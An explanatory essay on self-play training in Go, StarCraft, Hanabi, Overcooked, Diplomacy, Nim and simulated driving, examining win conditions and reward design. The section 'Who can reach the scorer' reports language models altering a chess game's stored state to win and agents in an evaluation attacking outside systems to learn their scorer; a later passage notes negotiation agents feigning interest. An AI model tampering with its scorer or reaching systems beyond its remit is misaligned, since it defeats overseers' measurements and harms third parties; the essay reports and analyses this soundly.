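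*SAI* (2019) reports an attempt to measure this habit. AlphaGo was not publicly available, so the researchers used Leela Zero, an open-source reconstruction of AlphaGo Zero. They compared it with their own program, SAI, which aims for high scores. They sampled 20 wins by each program and removed the names, and two strong amateur players then looked for suboptimal moves by the winner. The players found none in 18 of SAI's 20 wins and none in 11 of Leela Zero's 20. The sample is small, but if the two programs were equally prone to such moves, a difference this large would arise by chance in only about 1 in 77 comparisons.

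A designer who wants only to win has no reason to mind slack moves, but people who use a Go program as a teacher want to know the best move even when the game is already decided. According to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), programs trained only on wins also play badly in handicap games, where the weaker player starts with extra stones, because the chance of winning gives them little information in such a lopsided position. AlphaGo's play could also deteriorate when it was behind. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go programmer Anders Kierulf describes how, after falling behind in the fourth game against Lee Sedol, it began making threats that were easy to refute and lost it points or future opportunities.

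Rewarding the margin of victory seems an obvious remedy, but it changes which move is best. Suppose a player can choose between two moves:

- A cautious move wins by 1 point with probability 0.95 and loses by 1 point otherwise. Its expected margin is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points.
- A reckless move wins by 40 points with probability 0.6 and loses by 20 otherwise. Its expected margin is 24 − 8 = 16 points.

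A program trained on the margin would choose the reckless move and lose 40% of its games instead of 5%. The 2018 SAI paper predicts weaker play for this reason. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) describes the claim that AlphaGo's method fails when the score replaces the result as a "folklore statement". It asks why a program couldn't learn this way when people estimate scores as they play.

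KataGo uses a compromise, which *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) sets out. If *x* is the final difference in score, the program maximises the expected value of

sign(*x*) + *c* · *f*((*x* − *x*₀)/*b*).

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, *f* is an S-shaped function that levels off at −1 and +1, *x*₀ is the margin around which extra points matter most, *b* sets how quickly their value fades, and *c* sets the weight of the whole term. With *c* = 0.5, the margin can add at most 0.5. The result alone gives the cautious move an expected value of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 and the reckless move 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If *x*₀ is zero, KataGo would still choose the cautious move, because even the full bonus would raise the reckless one only to 0.7. The formula comes closer to what users want, but its designer had to do a modest amount of reward engineering, which Go supposedly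 doesn't need, to choose *f*, *c*, *x*₀ and *b*.

### Winning by speed, by contact and by own goal

The rules of StarCraft II don't limit how many commands a player may issue per minute. In January 2019, DeepMind showed an early version of AlphaStar beating two professional players. Observers complained that in some battles it had controlled its army with bursts of speed and precision that no human could match. The wins were valid under the rules, but they were weak evidence of the strategic skill that DeepMind wanted to demonstrate. For the later version that reached Grandmaster, DeepMind allowed at most 22 actions in any five seconds, not counting repeated commands, and made the program view the map through a movable camera, as people do. It settled these constraints with Dario Wünsch, one of the two professionals the early version had beaten.

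The limits changed what AlphaStar could do but not its reward for winning. This is a neat way to repair an incomplete win condition, because the agent has no penalty to trade off against a victory. However, someone still had to choose the number 22, and they couldn't determine from the win rate which number was fair.

Sony's racing program Gran Turismo Sophy, described in *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022), needed changes to the reward itself. A computer can determine exactly who finishes first in the video game Gran Turismo, but racing also has a code of sportsmanship. Drivers should not ram a rival or force one off the track, and human stewards decide who was to blame for a collision. Wurman and colleagues call these rules important but "under-specified". They rewarded the agent for progress around the course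 and for overtaking. They also set separate penalties for any collision, for running into a car from behind, and for contact they considered unsporting.

The team had to tune these penalties by hand because no formula determined their right size. If they were too small, the agent would gain by pushing other cars aside, and if they were too large, it would learn to give way whenever a rival came near. In July 2021, four Sophy cars lost a team event against four leading human drivers by 86 points to 70. After the agent was revised, Sophy won the October rematch by 104 to 52.

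People exploit incomplete rules too. In January 1994, Barbados and Grenada met in a qualifying match for the Caribbean Cup football tournament. The organisers had ruled that no match could end in a draw, and that a goal in extra time would end the match and count double. Barbados needed to win by two goals to qualify; otherwise Grenada would go through. Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. With little time left to restore the two-goal lead, Barbados deliberately scored an own goal. If the score stayed 2–2, the match would go to extra time, where a single goal would give Barbados the two-goal win it needed.

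Grenada could now qualify with either a 3–2 win or a 3–2 defeat, so its players tried to score at both ends for the last few minutes while Barbados defended both goals. The score stayed level, and Barbados scored in extra time to win 4–2. Every goal was valid and the referee applied the rules correctly. The organisers had wanted decisive matches but had not considered that a team might gain by scoring against itself.

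### Who can reach the scorer

None of these players changed how anyone calculated the result. A chess experiment shows that whether an agent can do so depends on what it can do besides play. Checkmate is exact, and for a designer who wants only a win by legal play, it is also complete. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues at Palisade Research (2025) asked language models to win against a strong chess engine. The models could run general commands on the computer that hosted the game, as well as play moves.

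Some language models told to win at chess against an engine altered the stored state of the game in their own favour instead of trying to outplay it. OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, attempted this in 37 percent of its games and won that way in 6 percent. DeepSeek's R1, another reasoning model, also tried it without any hint from the researchers, though less often. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tried it only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work. All four models are old by now, and one can argue that an instruction to win did not clearly forbid what they did. That affects how much blame they deserve, but not the point about win conditions. The rules of chess were the same as AlphaZero's, but a win was no longer evidence of good play because the player could rewrite the board.

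In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had attacked outside systems, apparently to learn how their scorer worked.

Neither case involved self-play. The chess experiment only tested models that had already been trained. An AlphaZero agent could not have behaved that way, because it can only choose among legal moves. Silver and colleagues note that the actions available in Go amount to little more than placing a stone on the board. Separate, fixed code determines which moves are legal, what position follows each move, and the result when the game ends.

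The agent controls only *a*. It has no action that changes *A*, *f* or *g*, or that writes directly to the memory where the program stores the board. Training can change which legal moves the agent chooses, but it cannot add a kind of action that the interface lacks, however capable the network becomes.

The protection has limits. If *f* or *g* contained an error that some sequence of legal moves could trigger, training might find that sequence and reinforce it. A narrow set of actions also does not make an incomplete win condition complete, since KataGo's first adversary won on a technicality using only legal moves. And because the protection comes from the interface, it does not automatically extend to other agents that pursue an exact goal. An agent that repairs software or runs experiments needs to read files and execute programs, so its designers have to keep the scorer where the agent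 cannot use those abilities to reach it.

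## Games with exact outcomes where self-play fails

In some games with exact scores that agents can't tamper with and simulators that need little compute, self-play produces agents that do almost perfectly with copies of themselves and badly with everyone else. Most of these games reward cooperation. Go and chess largely avoid the problem because they are two-player zero-sum games. Much of self-play's success in them comes from that structure, though people tend to credit the exact result.

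### What zero-sum structure adds

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first player wins a point if the sides match and loses a point if they differ. Suppose the first player shows heads with probability *p* and the second with probability *q*. The first player's expected result is

*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*) − *p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = (2*p* − 1)(2*q* − 1).

If *p* is 0.5, the first factor is zero, so the expected result is 0 whatever the opponent does. With any other *p*, an opponent can make the player lose on average. For example, a player who shows heads 60 percent of the time loses an average of 0.2 points per round to an opponent who always shows tails. When both players choose 50/50, neither can gain by changing, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

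In every finite two-player zero-sum game, each player has an equilibrium strategy that guarantees a certain expected result, the value of the game, against any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, add that self-play could in principle solve any such game, given enough computing power and memory. Noam Brown's remark that self-play works for two-player zero-sum games rests on this guarantee.

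The guarantee applies to an equilibrium strategy, which a self-play program may never reach. An agent that always learned to beat its latest version at matching pennies would switch between heads and tails forever. Algorithms proven to converge learn from the whole history of play, and often only the average of their successive strategies approaches the equilibrium. KataGo's defeats show that a very strong program can still be far from equilibrium.

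Now change the payoffs so that the players want the same thing. Each chooses left or right, and both score 1 if they choose the same side and 0 otherwise. Self-play soon settles on one side, and the pair scores 1.0 every time. But nothing in the game favours left over right, so about half of all training runs will settle on each. If agents from two independent runs meet, their average score is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

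Longer training cannot help, because every agent already gets the highest possible score with its own partner. With *k* equally good conventions, the average score with new partners falls to 1/*k*.

Mistakes also have different effects in competitive and cooperative games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the competitive game, the agent expects the human to hold it to 3 points, but gets 7 when the human errs. In the cooperative game, it expects the human to help it reach 8 points, but gets 1 when the human chooses badly. An agent trained only with competent copies of itself therefore risks little against weaker human opponents, but can do badly with weaker human partners.

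### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. They try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They can use a limited number of hints to tell a partner which cards have a particular colour or number, and three wrong plays end the game. The rules and scoring are exact and quick to simulate.

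Players who exchange hints have an incentive to develop a code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of two agents that use the hint "blue" to mean "play your first card from the left". The code saves hints and raises the score, as long as the partner knows it.

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, measured how much self-play depended on such codes. They trained 12 agents with each of four methods, using four network designs and three random seeds per design. They then compared each agent's score with its training partner to its score in cross-play, where it was paired with the other agents trained by the same method. The base method was SAD, one of the strongest self-play methods for Hanabi at the time.

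| Training method | Score with its own partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with an extra prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The scores that training maximises differ by less than 0.2 points, while the cross-play scores differ by almost 20. In one mismatched pair, an agent hinted a colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took it to mean "play your second card".

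Hu and colleagues' method, Other-Play, changes the partner during training. Training usually maximises *J*(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the two players use strategies π₁ and π₂. Other-Play maximises the average of *J*(π₁, φ(π₂)), where φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged. In Hanabi, φ shuffles the colours separately for each player, so a code that depends on "blue" stops working.

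A simpler game shows why Other-Play helps. Two strangers must each pull one of ten levers, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play learns to pull one of the nine, but a partner from another run will choose the same one only a ninth of the time, for an average score of 0.11. Relabelling can swap the nine identical levers with each other but not with the tenth, so agents trained with Other-Play choose the tenth and score 0.9 with strangers trained the same way. Other-Play does require people to specify which relabellings leave the game unchanged.

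The team also recruited 20 people from a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a leading self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. When compared on the same deck, Other-Play scored higher in 15 of 20 cases and tied in two. With the self-play agent, 85 percent of games ended early because the players had used up their three lives.

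That self-play agent had averaged 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seeds. Its score with these near-identical partners was evidently a poor guide to how well it would play with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) addresses this weakness by examining how robust coordination algorithms are to implementation details.

A method that scores higher with its training partners can score lower with unfamiliar ones. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) compares Other-Play in three-player Hanabi with a method whose first-level agents use no conventions. Other-Play agents scored 23.98 with themselves but 17.36 in cross-play, where they played with agents they had not trained with. The convention-free agents scored 20.52 with themselves and 20.41 in cross-play.

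Hanabi's rules specify the scoring exactly but not who the agent will play with, so designers have to choose its partners separately. Self-play trains an agent to score well with its own copy. That is the right objective if the agent will only ever work with copies, as in a fleet of identical robots, but not if the designers want it to play well with people. Someone who believes a crisp win condition is sufficient could reply that the condition was incomplete in the second case, but that defense works only if a "complete" condition includes the choice of partners as well as the scoring. Leaving unfamiliar players out of training matters less in a two-player zero-sum game, because an equilibrium strategy's guarantee holds against every opponent.

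### Cooking and bargaining with people

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and carry it to a serving counter, and both receive 20 points per soup. The researchers added small rewards for useful steps, such as putting an onion in the pot, and reduced them to zero during training.

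One study compared agents trained by self-play, agents trained in a population of other agents, and agents trained with a model of human play. The human model was built from only about 16 recorded games for each of five kitchens. Each of 60 online participants was assigned one type of agent and played with it in all five kitchens. Agents trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than both other types. They were clearly ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other types in the remaining two.

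In one kitchen with two pots, self-play agents had learned to use only the top one. When a person began filling the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for soup from the top. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the agents expected everyone to move in the same direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. The effect was smaller with real participants than with simulated ones. Carroll and colleagues suspect this is because people learned to work around the agents' habits. The score counted soups correctly in all these games, but the agents had never trained with a cook who used the other pot.

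The human model may have helped merely by exposing agents to more varied situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, since population training should also provide variety and had the same trouble, but they did not rule it out. Later work offers more support for variety. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested CoMeDi, an agent trained on a range of conventions, with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. The paper reports that CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to exceed the average score of people paired with an expert human, but this was one small kitchen and the result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). In *CooT* (2025), the agent instead adapts to an unfamiliar partner as they play.

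Training with varied partners still doesn't cover anything the score omits. In a version of Overcooked with tomatoes, a person might dislike onions and want to make only tomato soup. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes an agent, trained with a pool of self-play partners, that added onions to such a partner's tomatoes. The mixed soup matched no order and earned nothing. Practice with partners who made onion soup in different ways would not have prepared the agent for this one, whose preference earned no points under the rules.

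Bargaining adds a conflict of interest. In *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017), pairs of agents negotiated in English over a few books, hats and balls. Each agent had its own private values for the items, totalling 10 points. If they reported different deals, both scored zero. The program first learned to imitate 5,808 human negotiations, then practised to raise its score.

When the team let both sides learn during this practice, their language drifted away from human English. The paper mentions this in one sentence and gives no measurements. The drift happened because the payoff depended only on who got which items, so any code that both agents understood worked as well as English. The researchers froze one side as a copy of the original imitator and trained the other on human dialogue again after every four practice updates.

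This kept the language usable but left another gap, as the results show. The scores below count failed negotiations as zero.

| Agent | Score against the imitator | Score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| After practice | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |
| After practice, with look-ahead | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2% |

Practice raised the score against the frozen partner by 1.7 points and slightly lowered it against people. The practised agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but they tended to repeat the same demand, and people often walked away with nothing rather than give in. The imitator was much less likely to walk away. Lewis and colleagues also found agents feigning interest in worthless items so they could later "concede" them. The payoff rewarded this deception, and a designer who objected to it would have had to add a penalty.

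### Diplomacy and the number of players

Diplomacy is zero-sum, but it has seven players. Each commands armies and fleets on a map of Europe and wins by controlling 18 of its 34 supply centres. All players move at once. A unit can support another player's unit, and although only one player can win outright, it is hard to get far without support from others. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they have to signal their intentions through their moves.

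An earlier paper comes close to a controlled test of the sufficiency claim. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA by self-play, with no human data or reward shaping. It became superhuman in a two-player variant with the same map and victory condition as the seven-player game. They then trained DORA for the seven-player game. One agent based on human data did extremely poorly against six DORA agents, but one DORA agent also underperformed against six agents based on human data.

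Self-play probably failed in the second game because it found an equilibrium, one of several, that does not fit with how people play. "No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch" favours this explanation. The second game is also larger and harder, but insufficient training would not easily explain why DORA did so well among its copies.

The 2022 paper responded by anchoring self-play to human behaviour. While planning its moves, each simulated player *i* maximises

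*u*ᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ *D*ₖₗ(πᵢ ‖ τᵢ).

Here *u*ᵢ is the expected score when player *i* uses strategy πᵢ and the others use π₋ᵢ. The strategy τᵢ comes from a network that imitates human players, and *D*ₖₗ measures how far πᵢ departs from it. A larger λ keeps the player closer to human habits and gives less weight to the score. The resulting agent, Diplodocus, models the other players with a range of values for λ and uses a low one itself, so it searches for a strong response to fairly human play.

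An agent that started from the human network still drifted away from human play when it trained without the anchor. In a mixed population of AI agents, it scored 15 percent of the points, compared with 13 percent for DORA and 28 or 29 percent for two versions of Diplodocus.

The team also ran a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six humans, so an equal share of the points would be about 14 percent. The best version of Diplodocus averaged 27 percent and ranked first among participants with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd of 43. Another agent, trained only against imitations of people, averaged 23 percent. Standard errors were about four points, so the results do not clearly show that Diplodocus was better than this agent or the best humans. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from self-play and how much from a good model of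 people. Meta's Cicero, from the same year, also combined planning with a model of human play, in the full version of the game where players negotiate in English.

Self-play does not always fail in games with more than two players. Bakhtin and colleagues point out that it also succeeded at six-player poker, where the two-player guarantee no longer applies but players have little to gain from cooperating. Diplomacy's exact score left out the expectations that human players bring to an alliance, so the researchers had to add these through τ and use λ to set how strongly to enforce them.

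### Nim and the limits of the network

Nim is a two-player, zero-sum game that always produces a winner, but self-play can still do badly at it, for a different reason. Players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

There is a simple rule for perfect play. Write the size of each heap in binary and count the 1s in each column. A player about to move can win if at least one column has an odd count, and does so by making every count even. Here are five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9:

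| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Number of 1s** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. This leaves two, written 0010, and makes the counts 0, 2, 2 and 4.

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) tested an AlphaZero-style program they had trained on Nim. In one position, the network gave a 97.4 percent probability to taking eight counters, which loses. The search did not correct the mistake, giving the winning move only about nine of its roughly 4.2 million visits (0.00021 percent).

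The problem worsened as the board got larger. With five heaps, the network learned to tell winning positions from losing ones about 90 percent of the time. Its accuracy was a little over 60 percent with six heaps and close to the 50 percent expected from guessing with seven. The seven-heap game has only 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess or Go. Its starting position has three winning moves, and millions of simulations failed to identify any of them. The programs' ratings against their own earlier versions still generally rose, although the seven-heap rating eventually levelled off. In a summary from Queen Mary University of London, Riis warns that "impressive performance alone is not proof that a system has learned the underlying principle".

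The difficulty comes from parity, whether a count is odd or even. In Nim, hiding one heap can make the rest of the board useless for predicting the winner, whereas hiding a small part of a Go board usually leaves a fair idea of who is ahead. A network that learns by gradually improving rough guesses therefore has little to build on in Nim, and its poor predictions misdirect the search that should be producing better training data. Similar positions can arise in chess. In one constructed to mimic a small game of Nim, the strong self-play program Leela Chess Zero initially favoured a losing move, though its search found the right one within a few steps.

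Two further experiments point to the network as the cause. Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a lookup table that had a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the table was about twice as accurate as the network at choosing moves. They then changed the rules so that each player could take counters only from certain heaps. This removes the need for parity, because the best plan is to take one counter at a time. With the same starting heaps and training set-up, the program learned this plan within ten rounds of training.

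The evidence is weaker for the larger boards, where play was worst, because both experiments used five heaps. The lookup table also chose better moves than the network but was no better at judging who was winning. Zhou and Riis used a small network and modest computing power, and they acknowledge not trying every design or setting, so they do not claim that AlphaZero-style programs can never master Nim. Their type of network can represent parity in theory, but it failed to learn parity from self-play even though every finished game supplied a correct result.

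## Whether self-play needs an exact and cheap simulator

Chelsea Finn attributed the celebrated successes of game-playing programs to settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. In self-play, a simulator generates experience by computing what happens after each action, and it determines the result of the finished episode. These two functions may need different degrees of accuracy, which is easy to overlook in board games because the same short set of rules covers both. A driving simulator, for instance, can detect every collision between simulated cars and still be wrong about how real drivers behave.

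### MuZero and the rules it still needed

AlphaZero's search relied on the rules for the legal moves, the positions they lead to and the end of the game. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, replaced all three uses with a model that the program learns from its own games. Their program, MuZero, plays and learns as follows:

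1. A representation network turns the recent board positions into a list of numbers, the hidden state.
2. A dynamics network takes a hidden state and a candidate move. It outputs the next hidden state and a forecast of any immediate reward.
3. A prediction network takes each hidden state and outputs move probabilities **p** and an expected result *v*, the same two forecasts that AlphaZero's network makes.
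4. The tree search runs 800 simulations per move, using the dynamics network to step from one imagined position to the next. MuZero then draws its move from the visit counts.
5. The real game applies that move. When the game ends, its rules give a result of −1, 0 or +1.
6. Training picks a position from a recorded game and feeds the model the next five moves that the players actually made. It adjusts the three networks together to improve their forecasts at each step.

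The quantity that training reduces is a sum over those steps, from *k* = 0 to 5:

*l* = Σₖ [*ℓ*ʳ(*u*ₖ, *r*ₖ) + *ℓ*ᵛ(*z*ₖ, *v*ₖ) + *ℓ*ᵖ(**π**ₖ, **p**ₖ)] + *c*‖θ‖²

The three terms in brackets penalise errors in predicting the reward *u*, the result *z* and the search's move probabilities **π**. The last term is the same as in AlphaGo Zero. The formula does not require the hidden state to resemble a board, so the hidden state can omit anything that does not help predict these quantities.

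MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. At Go, MuZero's learned model worked as well as the true rules even when the program searched for 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari games, which MuZero plays alone, extra search stopped helping at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in these games.

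"Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" describes MuZero as working without any knowledge of the rules, which is true of its look-ahead. But in the training games, an exact simulator still applied every move, supplied the list of legal moves in the current position, and determined who had won. MuZero therefore shows that a program can plan without an exact simulator, but not that it can train by self-play without one.

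A program can also practise inside its learned model, as an agent did in *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The researchers hoped that the varied sequences the model generated would prepare an agent for unfamiliar opponents, even without self-play. They trained one agent with self-play and an otherwise identical one against a single baseline opponent. The second agent beat the baseline by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1 but lost to the self-play agent by 14.3 to 0.7, so the generated sequences had not made up for training against only one opponent.

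### Learning to drive among copies

Driving is a harder test, because no simulator reproduces real traffic exactly and driving has no winner. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of self-play's successes are in variants of zero-sum games, whereas driving probably isn't one. All drivers can arrive safely, and they often have to cooperate to do so.

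In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues trained a driving program at Apple entirely by self-play, without recordings of human drivers. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. One neural network controls all the moving cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The team estimates the cost at under $5 per million kilometres, which comes to less than $8,000 for a full run.

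The simulator takes little compute to run partly because it leaves so much out. It treats vehicles as rectangles on a nearly flat map, looking up their height only so that a car on a bridge does not collide with one underneath. It detects collisions but does not simulate their aftermath. The program receives the positions, sizes and speeds of up to 20 nearby road users directly, without cameras. Traffic lights change at random intervals, independently of each other, which is unrealistic. The designers relied on variety instead of realism. They added noise to the cars' movements, stretched and reflected the eight maps, made some drivers temporarily unable to see other vehicles, and made others brake for no reason.

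Deciding what counted as an accident required more precision. Once the program was very good, rare bugs in the simulator caused most of the remaining accidents. Some map files had gaps of less than a millimetre between lanes, and a car crossing one could count as having left the road. The team watched videos of the accidents, separated the program's mistakes from simulator bugs, and repaired the code over many rounds. Each round improved the training and the program's performance on outside tests.

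There is no win condition in this system. Each agent maximises a sum of nine terms, most with a weight drawn at random at the start of an episode:

| Term | Reward or penalty | Weight during training |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or destination | +1 | Fixed, though the required distance from the goal varies from 2 to 12 metres |
| Collision | Minus the weight and 0.1 for each metre per second of speed | 0 to 3 |
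| Leaving the road | Minus the weight | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing the line at a red light | Minus the weight | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or sudden changes in it | Minus the weight for each type of breach, at every step | 0 to 0.1 |
| Position and direction in the lane | Small rewards and penalties | Two weights, each varying at least thirtyfold |
| Moving forward | Small reward | Fixed |
| Reversing | Small penalty | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
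| Time spent moving | Very small penalty | Fixed |

In a collision at 5 metres per second, the most reckless driver loses 0.5 points, half the value of reaching a goal, and the most cautious driver loses 3.5. Each agent knows only its own weights, so it has to learn to cope with drivers whose priorities it cannot see. After training, the designers can choose a driving style by setting the weights, without retraining the network. This reduces the work of finding one correct set of weights in advance, but people still have to choose the terms, ranges and final values.

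Red lights show how the reward can interact with the design of the environment. Like many reinforcement learning systems, Gigaflow values a reward less the later it arrives, multiplying it by 0.999 for each 0.3-second step. Suppose an agent expects rewards worth 1 point beyond a red light. Waiting *T* seconds reduces their value by

1 − 0.999^(*T*/0.3),

which is about 0.03 for a 10-second light and 0.18 for a one-minute light. An agent with a red-light penalty of 0.1 would do better to wait at the first and drive through the second. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore capped red lights at 10 seconds during training. They report that the program also waited at the longer lights it later met in tests.

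Those tests used three driving benchmarks built by other organisations, and the team did not train on any of them. On nuPlan, which starts from recorded traffic scenes, the program scored 93.8 out of 100, against 92.2 for the best earlier system. On a set of long routes in the simulator CARLA, it scored 92 against 83. On Waymax, built from the driving company Waymo's recordings, it scored 99.2 against at most 94.3, though the team devised this overall score. The benchmarks also use different criteria for good driving. CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalise it at all.

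In Gigaflow, a simulated car travelled an average of 3 million kilometres before hitting something or leaving the road. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The figures are hard to compare because the simulated car shared the road only with copies of itself that the team had set to prioritise safety, and it did not have to recognise things such as cyclists in the rain. The benchmarks included cars that were not copies of the program, but most of these followed simple rules and none had a human driver reacting to it. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues say their work remains entirely in simulation.

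Even so, their results are strong evidence against the claim that self-play needs a crisp win condition. The program did well by standards other than its training reward, on a task with no winner and no agreed formula for good driving. Gigaflow's simulator could calculate all nine terms of the reward, so the results are compatible with a weaker claim, that self-play needs an exactly computable reward. But anyone who defends only the weaker claim gives up much of the original argument, because it allows a designer to use self-play without a result that captures everything that matters, if they are willing to do the reward engineering that AlphaZero avoided.

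### Stop signs, loopholes and half an hour of human driving

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues call their reward function "minimalistic". A later paper by another team describes the same reward as having nine individually tuned terms and cites it as an example of labour-intensive reward engineering. Eugene Vinitsky of New York University is an author of both papers.

A partial reproduction of Gigaflow suggests that results can depend heavily on the details. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained two driving programs on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They used a reward similar to Gigaflow's but networks about a tenth of the size. The program that was better at avoiding collisions trained on 57 years of simulated driving, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. It scored 29 out of 100 on CARLA's standard test routes, where Gigaflow's program scored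 93.

Some of the failures came directly from the reward. The simulator represented each red light as a line across the lane entering a junction, and the program learned to avoid the penalty by moving into the oncoming lane and driving round the end of the line. This accounted for an estimated 16 percent of the 110 red-light violations the team inspected. Most of the others probably arose because CARLA defines a violation differently and can penalise a car that crossed the line before the light turned red. Sisask and colleagues are surprised that Gigaflow's program committed so few violations, because as far as they can tell its traffic lights worked similarly.

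The stop-sign results are more encouraging about what self-play can teach. The map of Tartu did not distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so the team gave no reward for stopping at either. In 62 percent of the 117 stop-sign violations they watched, no other vehicle required the program to give way. In another 24 percent it stopped for traffic, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14 percent it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The program had largely learned to yield, because collisions were penalized, but it had no reason to stop at an empty junction. The requirement to stop there comes from the highway code, so designers have to add it to the training themselves.

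The reproduction also gives some evidence on how exact a simulator needs to be. In early runs the cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, so the team added a limit on grip. They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, their programs made no meaningful progress in CARLA, where cars respond differently to the controls. The variation helped the programs drive cars that the team had not modelled exactly.

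Variety is less useful for learning a convention, such as which side of the road to drive on. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, replaced Gigaflow's nine reward terms with +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. This reward is close to a win condition, but a car could earn it by arriving sideways or in reverse. To discourage such habits, they trained a network to imitate a small sample of human driving, then penalized cars during self-play for departing from what that network would do. A similar penalty kept Diplodocus close to human play in Diplomacy.

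They tested the programs among vehicles that followed recorded human journeys. Without human data, the program caused a collision in 2.1 percent of scenarios. With 30 minutes of human driving data, the rate fell to 0.7 percent, compared with 1.6 percent for an imitation-learning system trained on 52 days of driving. However, adding the 30 minutes of data also raised the share of scenarios in which the program left the road from 0.6 to 1.4 percent. The share it completed without either kind of failure therefore hardly changed, rising from 96.7 to 96.8 percent. The human data seems to have changed what kind of mistakes the program made more than how often it failed.

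The recorded vehicles could not react, so they were an imperfect substitute for people. Training also used human recordings to set up the scenarios, each of which lasted nine seconds and took its roads, starting positions and destinations from Waymo's data. The half hour of driving includes only the data used for the anchor.

Others have anchored self-play to much more human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025) used a model of human driving that, according to Cornelisse and colleagues, had learned from all 500,000 scenarios in Waymo's training data. *TerraZero* (2026) argues that an earlier method, which added imitation to self-play, ties the program to the recorded behaviour and discourages it from exploring beyond that. This is a drawback if the goal is to drive better than humans, but a program that shares the road with human drivers also has to be predictable to them.

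### A perfect record in simulated dogfights

The AlphaDogfight Trials of August 2020 had a much clearer result than driving does. DARPA, the research agency of the US military, invited eight companies to build programs to fly a simulated F-16 in close combat. According to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), the program from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, defeated the other seven and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 without the pilot firing a shot.

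Heron's program often turned straight towards its opponent, fired head-on and veered away at the last moment. The Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* reports that the program sometimes came within 100 feet of a collision, and that military pilots would not be allowed to use the tactic in their training contests. The tactic also worked well against the other programs, with 213 kills for 16 losses.

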